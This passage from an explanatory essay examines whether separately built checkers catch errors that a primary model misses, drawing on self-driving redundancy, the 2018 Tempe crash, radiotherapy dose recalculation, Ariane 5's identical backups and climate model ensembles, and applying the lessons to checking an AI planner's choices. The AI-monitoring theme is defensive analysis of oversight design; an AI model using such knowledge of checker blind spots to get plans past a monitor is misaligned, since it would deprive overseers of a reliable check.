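But if an error in something the sensors share, such as the lane estimate, makes the car ignore one pedestrian in 10,000, the true failure probability is about ten times the estimate. The test would probably not reveal this, because 1,000 encounters have a 90% chance of including no such case.

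### Evidence of independence

Mobileye's two fleets are evidence that each subsystem can drive without the other's sensors, but not that the subsystems fail in different situations. Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, compares the design to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone, which are unlikely to crash at the same moment. That is true of software crashes, but both phones would lose their signal if they shared a mobile network that went down.

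Neither *True Redundancy* nor Mobileye's description of its safety methodology reports how many situations both subsystems got wrong. To show with 95% confidence that both subsystems fail together less than once in 100 million hours, Mobileye would need about 300 million hours of driving without a joint failure, as much as it would need to test the combined car directly. The saving in test time therefore depends on assuming that the subsystems fail independently.

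Mobileye no longer presents a low failure rate as enough. In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) argue that a self-driving car should fail no more often than human drivers do, and that its developer must also eliminate unreasonable risks and be open about which risks it considers reasonable. These added requirements could help with a weakness that subsystems are known to share, because engineers would have to correct it even if it rarely caused a crash. They don't measure how independent the subsystems are.

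With BMW's method, engineers look for the causes of joint failures before the failures occur. After the first calculation, Werling and colleagues replace the assumption of independence with a diagram of the conditions that affect each part of the system. For example, rain shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and makes the road slippery. An engineer who treated these effects as unrelated would underestimate the risk, because late detections happen more often when the car needs more room to stop. Werling and colleagues recommend including even a weak influence if it affects several channels.

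The choice of tests determines which influences engineers find. In one example with simulated data, a team tests whether a sensor's detection distance depends on the blocking car's position and angle, the speed of BMW's car, and the rain. The team first runs 100 trials, changing one condition at a time from a low-speed baseline. Only position and speed appear to matter. The team then runs 96 trials covering all 16 combinations of high and low values, and finds that the angle matters too. The angle has a large effect at high speed and none at low speed, so the team could not have found it in the first trials.

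BMW's method also records the distance at which each channel detects an obstacle, not just whether it does so in time. This could make shared weaknesses easier to find. If radar and lidar both tend to detect angled cars late, engineers can notice the pattern in ordinary trials before both channels fail on the same car. The paper explains how to look for shared causes, but its numbers are illustrative and it doesn't report how many such causes BMW found.

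Simulations with deliberate faults provide further evidence. *The Safety Shell* (2023) compares several designs for self-driving cars and reports that collisions increased in three of them when a fault affected the world models of both the first and second channels. The second channel still had some value, since these designs kept the car safe in two of the seven tests. Adding a third channel, despite its limitations, also allowed the car to keep driving more often. Because researchers choose the faults, such tests show what happens after a shared fault but not how common shared faults are.

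### The cost of disagreement

When one subsystem detects an obstacle and the other doesn't, the car has to brake or continue. The rule for this choice affects both how often the car fails to brake for an obstacle and how often it brakes unnecessarily. The table below assumes that each subsystem misses one obstacle in 10,000 and falsely detects an obstacle in one of every 10,000 harmless scenes, and that all these errors are independent.

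| Rule for braking | Misses a real obstacle | Brakes in a harmless scene |
|---|---|---|
| One subsystem decides alone | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Either of two subsystems can trigger braking | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 5,000 |
| Both of two subsystems must agree | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| Two of three subsystems must agree | 1 in 33 million | 1 in 33 million |

The probabilities that two subsystems miss an obstacle can be multiplied only if either subsystem can trigger braking on its own, which nearly doubles the false alarms. Even a low false alarm rate can mean many unnecessary stops, because most scenes are harmless. If one scene in 100,000 contains a real obstacle, a car that brakes in one harmless scene in 5,000 makes about 20 unnecessary stops for every necessary one. The majority vote in BMW's design does well on both missed obstacles and false alarms, but it requires a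 third channel, and errors with a shared cause can undo its advantage too.

Automatic emergency braking is the most familiar checker of this kind. Bloomfield and Rushby wrote in 2024 that new passenger cars and light trucks in the United States would need it by September 2029. They say false alarms may occur because the system is in conditions it wasn't designed for, or because the main driving system is already planning another way to avoid the obstacle. Emergency braking can also be harsher than necessary, because slowing slightly a few seconds earlier might have been enough.

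A car that brakes suddenly risks being hit from behind. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), an accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, says that Uber's self-driving test fleet had 37 crashes and other incidents while under computer control between September 2016 and March 2018, not counting the fatal crash the report investigates. In 25 of these, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The figures don't show how many of these crashes followed unnecessary braking, and drivers also run into the back of cars driven by people. But the figures help explain why engineers worry about cars that stop unexpectedly.

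Waiting for a second reading before braking can reduce false alarms, but the car travels farther before it brakes. At 17 metres per second, a half-second wait adds 8.5 metres. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest having separate emergency systems for different conditions, such as highways and city traffic, and a selector that turns off the unsuitable ones. But the selector could turn off the system the car needs.

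Designers can also try to make the planner and checker agree more often. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (2019) recommends avoiding common causes of failure between the main channel and its supervisor while keeping their designs coherent. These aims can conflict. If engineers adjust the supervisor until it rarely flags the planner's normal driving, they may also remove some of the differences that would have let it flag a dangerous plan.

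### The Tempe collision

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 controlled by Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car came from the factory with City Safety, which could warn the driver of a collision and brake automatically for pedestrians and cyclists. City Safety had its own sensors and a different developer from Uber's system, so it could have acted as an independent check, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving.

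According to the NTSB, Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible for two reasons. The systems' radars used the same frequencies, so each was likely to misinterpret the other's signals. The car's brake module also had no way to assign priority if both systems sent it commands. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that many failures in complex systems come from unexpected interactions between components that each work correctly. A second system adds possible interactions, so engineers have to design it to work alongside the first.

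Uber's system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Its classification switched between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the system discarded her earlier positions, which showed that she was moving across the road. The system also was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only if it tracked someone continuously as a pedestrian.

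This was a blind spot in the world model, and the design of the emergency response made it more dangerous. The system predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber was concerned about false alarms, so it had programmed the system to suppress braking for one second while the system confirmed the hazard or the human operator took control. The system didn't alert the operator when that second began. When it ended, the system still couldn't avoid the collision within its braking limits. Uber hadn't designed it to brake hard just to make an unavoidable collision less severe, so it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually.

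A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the system predicted the collision. Police estimated that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 times the acceleration of gravity on that road. At this rate, it could have stopped in about 21 metres, ignoring the time the brakes take to reach full force, so even perfect braking would barely have avoided the impact. Under Uber's limits on how hard and how abruptly the system could brake, immediate braking would have lowered the impact speed only from 39 miles per hour to about 35.

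The operator was the remaining check. Video showed her looking down towards her phone for most of the last six seconds, and the NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was her failure to monitor the road and the driving system. It also cited Uber's poor procedures for assessing risk and supervising operators. Uber's test cars had carried two people until the autumn before the crash.

A human operator has a separate world model, but may pay less attention to a planner that rarely fails, which weakens the check. The operator in the NTSB case had completed the same route 73 times under computer control. The NTSB describes long periods of distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop paying attention to a system that usually works.

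### Volvo's simulations

After the crash, Volvo simulated how City Safety would have responded if it had been on. The company tried 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and the angle at which she crossed. In 17 of them, automatic braking avoided the collision by slowing the car enough for her to move out of its path. In the other three, it reduced the impact speed to less than 10 miles per hour.

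The table below compares the simulation with the actions of Uber's system.

| Seconds before the actual impact | Uber's system | Volvo's system in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | |
| 2.5 | Predicts that a bicycle will continue along the next lane | Warns the driver |
| 1.4 | | Starts emergency braking |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and suppresses braking | |
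| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins a gradual slowdown | |

Volvo's system would have started to brake only 0.2 seconds before Uber's system predicted the collision, so much of its advantage would have come from braking immediately. Volvo's warning shows more clearly what the second world model could have added. It would have come 1.3 seconds before Uber's system predicted any danger, and might have made the operator look up. The 17 successes don't depend on the warning, because the simulation assumed that the driver would not respond.

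Because Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, the simulation shows only that the braking could have been fast enough if the system had detected the woman as expected. She was wearing a dark coat at night, and her bicycle had no side reflectors. The car was also near City Safety's maximum speed for pedestrians and cyclists, which NTSB gives as 43 miles per hour. Its recorded speed was 43.8 miles per hour 1.5 seconds before impact and 43.2 a moment later.

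City Safety's 17 successes in 20 simulations don't mean it had an 85% chance of preventing the crash, because Volvo chose the variations to cover a range of possible movements and gave the woman a straight path and constant speed in each one. The simulations also don't show how often City Safety would have braked unnecessarily during the fleet's roughly 50,000 earlier trips on that route.

Physical tests support the result. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course, using the same car model at the same speed and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. In tests by the European safety programme Euro NCAP, another Volvo model with the same generation of technology avoided an adult dummy crossing its path at speeds of up to 37 miles per hour. Real sensors had to detect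 the pedestrian in these tests, which addresses the main weakness of the simulation. The NTSB concluded that switching off Volvo's system without replacing its full capabilities had removed a layer of safety.

Uber ran its own simulation with a version of its software from September 2018, which classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time to prevent the crash. This is weaker evidence of how the software would perform in other emergencies, because Uber's engineers had changed it after studying this crash, whereas Volvo's system existed before the crash.

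When Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking stayed on while Uber's system was driving. Uber had changed the frequency of its own radars, and the two companies had agreed on which system's braking command would take priority in different circumstances. Uber had also removed the one-second delay, and reported no increase in false alarms. But it was testing at no more than 25 miles per hour, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. A car's braking distance at 25 miles per hour is less than a third of what it is at 45, so its system doesn't have to predict as far ahead. This result is therefore weak evidence about how often false alarms would happen at the speed of the Tempe crash.

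## Separately built models in radiotherapy, rocketry and climate science

Mobileye and BMW explain why their separate models should fail in different situations, but neither company's account includes a count of the situations that two models both got wrong. Radiotherapy and climate science have records closer to such a count, because people in both fields compare several models' predictions with measurements. In rocketry, the inquiry into a lost launcher describes in detail what happened when the second unit was a copy of the first.

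### How hospitals check a radiation dose

In radiotherapy, a machine called a linear accelerator aims beams of X-rays at a tumour from several directions. In intensity-modulated radiotherapy (IMRT), the machine also varies the strength of each beam across its width, so there are too many possible settings for a person to compare. The planner is software that searches for settings to give the tumour the prescribed dose while sparing the organs around it. Its world model is the dose calculation, which predicts the dose from a CT scan of the patient and a model of how the machine's beams travel through tissue.

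Hospital staff usually check the plan before treatment. In a measurement-based check, they deliver the plan to a block or cylinder containing radiation detectors and compare the readings with the dose that the planning software predicts for that object. In an independent recalculation, a second program recalculates the dose from the finished plan, using its own method and its own model of the machine. Zhu, Stathakis and colleagues, in *Report of AAPM Task Group 219 on independent calculation-based dose/MU verification*, call independent dose verification a mainstay of quality assurance in radiotherapy.

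The second program is only partly independent. The table below shows where it gets its information and gives an example of an error that both calculations would share.

| Information | Source for the second program | Error that both calculations would share |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's anatomy | The same CT scan | The patient has lost weight since the scan |
| The position of the tumour | The same outline | A doctor drew the outline too small |
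| The machine's settings | The same plan file | The machine doesn't carry out the settings accurately |
| The machine's beams | Its own beam model | Staff have adjusted the beam model to match faulty data in the planning software |
| The physics of dose | Its own method of calculation | Both methods are inaccurate near metal implants |

### What the second calculation caught

*Independent recalculation outperforms traditional measurement-based IMRT QA methods in detecting unacceptable plans* (Kry, Glenn and colleagues, 2019) compared the two kinds of check on plans whose real results were known. The evidence came from the Imaging and Radiation Oncology Core (IROC), an American organisation that tests hospitals before they take part in clinical trials. Each hospital plans and delivers a treatment to a phantom, a model of a head and neck with detectors inside. IROC then compares the dose measured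 in the phantom with the dose the hospital planned.

The hospitals also submitted the results of their own measurement-based checks. Kry and colleagues recalculated the dose for 339 phantom results with a commercial program, Mobius3D. At common clinical thresholds, the recalculation flagged 12 times as large a share of the failing phantoms as the hospitals' checks did.

Kry's conference presentation of the work covered 337 results, including 18 failed phantoms. The recalculation caught 13 of the 18 failures, a sensitivity of 72%, and the hospitals' checks caught one, a sensitivity of 6%. With so few failures, the recalculation's true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 90%, but its advantage over the hospitals' checks is too large to attribute to chance.

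Both checks missed either four or five of the 18 bad plans, because the recalculation missed five and the hospitals' checks can have caught at most one of those. If the two checks failed independently, they would be expected to miss 4.7 together. The close match doesn't show that they were independent, because a check that misses 17 plans out of 18 will miss nearly everything the other one misses, whether or not their errors are related.

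At the usual thresholds, the recalculation caused more false alarms than the hospitals' checks. Across all thresholds, though, its AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.60 for the hospitals' checks (0.5 is no better than chance). Neither method reliably detected modest errors, where the phantom's dose was poor but still within IROC's limits.

A calculation predicted the outcome better than a measurement did, and *Institutional Patient-specific IMRT QA Does Not Predict Unacceptable Plan Delivery* had already reported a sensitivity of only 2% to 18% for hospitals' own checks, based on 855 phantom irradiations between 2003 and 2013. One likely reason is that the measurement, though independent of the software's model, doesn't test the prediction for the patient. Staff have to use the planning software to make a new prediction for the detector block, which is much simpler than a human body. If the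 software handles uniform plastic well but the boundary between bone and air badly, the readings will match the new prediction and the error in the patient's plan will remain.

Errors in the planning software seem to have contributed to many of the phantom failures. *Treatment Planning System Calculation Errors Are Present in Most Imaging and Radiation Oncology Core-Houston Phantom Failures* (2017) recalculated 259 irradiations and found considerable errors by the software in 17% of all the irradiations and 68% of the failed ones. The other failures presumably had other causes, such as a machine that didn't deliver the planned beams. A recalculation from the plan file can't detect such problems, which may explain some of the failures that Kry's recalculation missed.

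*Dose calculation errors as a component of failing IROC lung and spine phantom irradiations* compared the hospital's calculation and the recalculation with the dose that reached the phantom. For 86 plans on a model of the spine, the recalculation was more accurate than the hospital's software in 47% of all cases and 93% of the cases that failed. Part of that difference follows from how failure is defined. A phantom fails when the planned dose is far from the measured dose, so almost any other reasonable prediction would be closer. Even so, a checker needs to be accurate on the plans that fail.

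### Adjusting the checker to match the planner

Mobius3D includes a beam model for each type of accelerator. According to *Comprehensive Patient-Specific Intensity-Modulated Radiation Therapy Quality Assurance Comparing Mobius3D/FX to Conventional Methods*, these models come from IROC's measurements of hundreds of machines across the United States. Kry and colleagues used standard models of this kind, so a hospital's mistake in measuring its own machine could not affect the recalculation.

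A hospital that installs the program may lose some of this independence. Staff compare the program's beam data with the data in their planning software and can change the program's values if the two disagree. This makes the check more accurate when the standard model is a poor match for an unusual machine, but if the planning software's data are wrong, it copies the error into the program.

Staff have a reason to make such adjustments, since every false alarm takes up their time. Hoffmann (2025), in *Independent secondary dose calculation for patient-specific quality assurance*, notes that a disagreement between the two calculations may come from an error in either or both. He argues that the best way to reduce false alarms is to make the second calculation more accurate. He also notes that in everyday practice hospitals usually can't find out which plans were bad. A hospital can therefore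 count how often its two programs disagree, but it can't tell from its own records how often both were wrong, whereas IROC can find this out with its phantoms.

Newer comparisons are less favourable to recalculation than Kry's. *Sensitivity and specificity of secondary dose calculation and phantom QA for head-and-neck plans*, a 2023 study, used plans with deliberate errors to compare the recalculation program RadCalc with ArcCheck, a cylinder of detectors, and found them about equally good. The choice of criterion made more difference than the choice of method. The usual criterion is the share of points where two dose maps agree within a few per cent or a few millimetres. On that criterion, RadCalc's AUROC was only 0.68 to 0.71 and ArcCheck's was 0.76 to 0.80. RadCalc's was 0.86 when the criterion was the largest deviation in dose to the target.

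The two results may differ because Kry and colleagues studied real failures and the routine checks of many hospitals, whereas the later study used errors chosen by its researchers. RadCalc and ArcCheck together detected more errors than either did alone, at the same rate of false alarms. This is direct evidence that a calculation and a measurement miss partly different errors, which Kry's 18 failures were too few to show.

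Sun Nuclear's *Addressing Misconceptions on IMRT QA* (2021) calls the superiority of recalculation a misconception. The company makes ArcCheck, one of the devices that did badly in Kry's comparison, so it has an interest in the answer. *A pathway away from measurement-based patient-specific QA*, a review from December 2025, reports that every Mobius3D study it covered was favourable. Most of the studies it describes tested whether Mobius3D's dose agreed with measurements or with the planning software. Good agreement shows that Mobius3D is accurate on typical plans, but not that it catches the plans the planning software gets wrong.

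Some plans are also hard for the checker to judge. Li and Price (2023), in *Commissioning of Mobius3D/FX for patient-specific quality assurance*, compared the checker's verdicts with measurements for 168 plans at a New York hospital and found 23 wrong verdicts. The plans it misjudged involved lung tissue, metal implants, very small targets or high-energy beams to the breast. Planning software may well have trouble with some of the same patients, because dose is harder to calculate where the density of the body changes sharply. If so, the two programs will fail together more often than they would if they failed independently at the same average rates, as in Eckhardt and Lee's formula.

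Of the three fields, radiotherapy is the closest to AI planning. The planning software searches a very large number of settings, so the plans that failed on phantoms include any that it chose because of an error in the dose model. The recalculation isn't part of the search, so the software can't select plans for passing it.

But the radiotherapy plans all have the same form, and both dose models rest on the same well-tested physics. A planner that can send a robot anywhere in a building, using a model learned from camera images, can get into more kinds of situations that its model handles poorly. The 72% is therefore better evidence that an independent check can be worth having than of how well one would work elsewhere.

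### Two copies on Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 broke up on its first flight, about 39 seconds after the ignition sequence started. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996) gives the findings of the board of inquiry, which Lions chaired.

The rocket had two inertial reference systems, which measured its movement and calculated its speed and the direction it was pointing. The main computer used one to steer, and the other ran in parallel as a backup. The two systems had identical hardware and software.

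The software came almost unchanged from the older Ariane 4. It included a function that aligned the unit before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, when it was useless. Engineers had added this extra running time more than ten years earlier so that they could restart an interrupted countdown quickly, and it had been useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and didn't need it, but the engineers kept it so that both rockets would use the same software.

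The alignment function calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal speed, then converted it to a 16-bit integer, which can't hold a number above 32,767. On Ariane 4, the value stayed well below the limit. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast, and 36.7 seconds into the sequence the value exceeded the limit. The conversion failed, and the backup unit shut down.

The active unit failed in the same way about 0.05 seconds later. The main computer tried to switch to the backup, but the backup had already stopped. The active unit was now transmitting diagnostic data instead of measurements, and the main computer treated the data as a real change in the rocket's direction. It swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct an error that didn't exist. The rocket turned sharply, and the force of the air tore it apart.

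The inquiry board found that the engineers had planned mainly for random hardware faults, which explains both the backup and the order to shut down. If a component wears out in one unit, it makes sense to turn that unit off and use the other, because the same component is unlikely to wear out in both at once. But the two units ran the same program on almost the same measurements, so any input that made the software fail in one was bound to make it fail in the other. Lions notes that two healthy units were switched off as a result. The backup was therefore no more independent than checking a plan with the planner's own model on a second computer.

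### Whether different software would have saved the rocket

A second team working from the same specification might have avoided the fault, since it depended on details of the code. Engineers had found seven variables that could cause such an error and protected four of them. They believed the other three could never become too large, and left them unprotected partly to limit the load on the computer. Other programmers could have protected the variable that caused the fault or stored it in a larger format.

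However, the specification created three of the conditions for the accident. It required the alignment function to keep running after lift-off, it required a unit to shut down after any software error, and it left out the planned path of Ariane 5. A second team would have had the same instructions and lacked the same information, much like the programmers who shared faults because of an incomplete specification. If its program had encountered any other unexpected value, it too would have shut down.

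None of the board's 14 recommendations specifically calls for a backup with separately written software. The board recommended switching off the alignment function at lift-off, including the rocket's path in specifications and tests, and requiring sensors to keep sending their best estimate after an error. More generally, it wanted engineers to assume software is faulty until they can show it is correct.

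A better test could also have caught the fault. Before the launch, engineers ran many simulations of the complete flight with much of the real equipment connected, but they replaced both inertial units with specially written software that imitated them. They had planned to include the real units but changed the plan in 1992, partly because each unit had already passed its own tests and partly because the laboratory couldn't generate test signals as precise as the navigation software needed. The board accepted that these reasons were technically valid but thought the engineers had taken a clear risk. After the accident, investigators ran the real software with data from the flight, and it failed exactly as it had in the air.

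The imitation units were a separately built model, but they gave the wrong answer because they left out the real unit's internal limit. This problem differs from copying, because a checker with its own developers and code can still omit the feature that causes the failure.

This accident shows that a model's long record of success may be weak evidence about a new use of it, though one accident can't show how often backups fail in this way. Ariane 4 had flown safely with this software because its path never took the value near the limit. Changing the rocket was enough to break the software, even though nobody was searching for a path that would do so. A planner that compares thousands of plans will often choose one unlike those its model has dealt with before. If the checker is a copy of that model, its record of success won't apply to that plan either.

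### How many climate models there are

Climate scientists can't wait until 2100 to test a prediction for that year, so they run many models from different research centres and often average the results, hoping the errors will cancel out. This works well only if the models make different errors.

Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, tested this with 24 of the models behind the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. They compared each model's simulation of the climate from 1979 to 1999 with observations of 35 quantities, such as rainfall, wind and sea temperature. For each place on the map, they calculated

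e = (f − o) / σ,

where f is the simulated average, o is the observed average and σ is a measure of how much the observations vary there. This gave a map of errors for each model and quantity. Two models with similar maps are wrong in the same places and in the same direction.

To turn these similarities into a number, Pennell and Reichler calculated the correlation between the maps of every pair of models. Their formula uses the eigenvalues of the resulting table, but it is equivalent to

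effective number = M² / (sum of all the squared correlations in the table),

where M is the actual number of models. The sum counts each pair twice and includes each model's correlation of 1 with itself. With three unrelated models, the sum is 3 and the effective number is 9/3, or 3. With three identical models, the sum is 9 and the effective number is 1. Two identical models and one unrelated model give 9/5, or 1.8, so the result isn't quite a count of the distinct models.

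If every pair of 24 models had a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of models would be 3.6. Pennell and Reichler found a similar number, between three and four. They then removed the part of each model's errors that matched the average error of all 24, to see whether the models otherwise differed. The effective number rose only to about 7.5.

A second method, which compares places instead of models, gave a similar answer. The 24 models make 24 errors at any one place and another 24 at a distant place. If the models are independent, the correlation r between these two lists of errors should be small and due only to chance. The standard transformation z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)] should then give values with a variance of about 1/(M − 3) for M models, or 1/21 for 24. The actual variance was larger, as it would be with fewer independent models. With the common error removed, it implied an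 effective number of about 9.

The lower figure of three to four is more relevant to a checker, because comparing the models cannot reveal an error they all share. Some of that shared error could come from imperfect observations, just as a wrong answer key makes two language models appear to share a mistake.

The effective number also depends on what the models are used for. In the example with correlations of 0.5, averaging 24 models reduces the typical error only as much as averaging about two independent models would. By either measure, adding more models of the same kind gains little. After removing the common error, Pennell and Reichler estimated that a 25th model would add only 1% to 1.5% new information, compared with about 4% if the models were independent.

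### Model families and weights

Some of the similarity comes from shared code or a shared institution. Nine pairs of models had clearly related errors even after Pennell and Reichler removed the common part, and each pair had at least one of these links. In *Climate model genealogy*, Masson and Knutti (2011) grouped models by how temperature and rainfall vary in their simulations. They also found strong similarities between models from the same institution, between successive versions of a model, and between models that use versions of the same atmospheric component. The last finding matters when choosing a checker, because two centres can publish models under different names that contain largely the same atmospheric code.

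One remedy is to give closely related models less weight. Suppose three versions of one model each predict 2 degrees of warming, and two unrelated models predict 3 and 4 degrees. The plain average is 2.6 degrees, but it rises to 3 degrees if the three versions count as one model. *A Representative Democracy to Reduce Interdependency in a Multi-Model Ensemble* (Sanderson, Knutti and Caldwell, 2015) addresses this problem. The same idea could apply to a majority vote among checkers, where three models trained from one starting network should probably not outvote two others.

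Weighting by family corrects only for the duplicates, though. When Pennell and Reichler removed six models that had close relatives in the group, the effective number rose by less than 10%, so most of the similarity was between models that were not closely related. They suggest that these models resemble one another because their designers use similar levels of detail, numerical methods and simplified formulas for processes, such as cloud formation, that are too small to simulate directly. Changing the developer therefore adds little independence if all the developers learned to build models in the same way.

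The study measured errors in simulating the present climate, which may not be the errors that matter for predicting change. Pennell and Reichler acknowledge this, citing research that found little connection between how well a model simulates the average climate and how well it simulates trends.

Climate models are also rarely used to search through many options. Someone who uses them to choose a policy may compare only a handful, whereas the planner on the Wall task compared 9,000 plans for a single decision. By the earlier formula for selection, the more options the first model is used to compare, the more the second model will overrate the choice. If the errors of the planner's model and the checker's have a correlation of 0.5, and a person uses the first model to choose among three equally good options, the second model will overrate the choice by about 0.4 times the typical error. If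 a planner chooses among 10,000 unrelated plans, the second model will overrate the choice by about 1.9 times the typical error, even though the correlation is the same.
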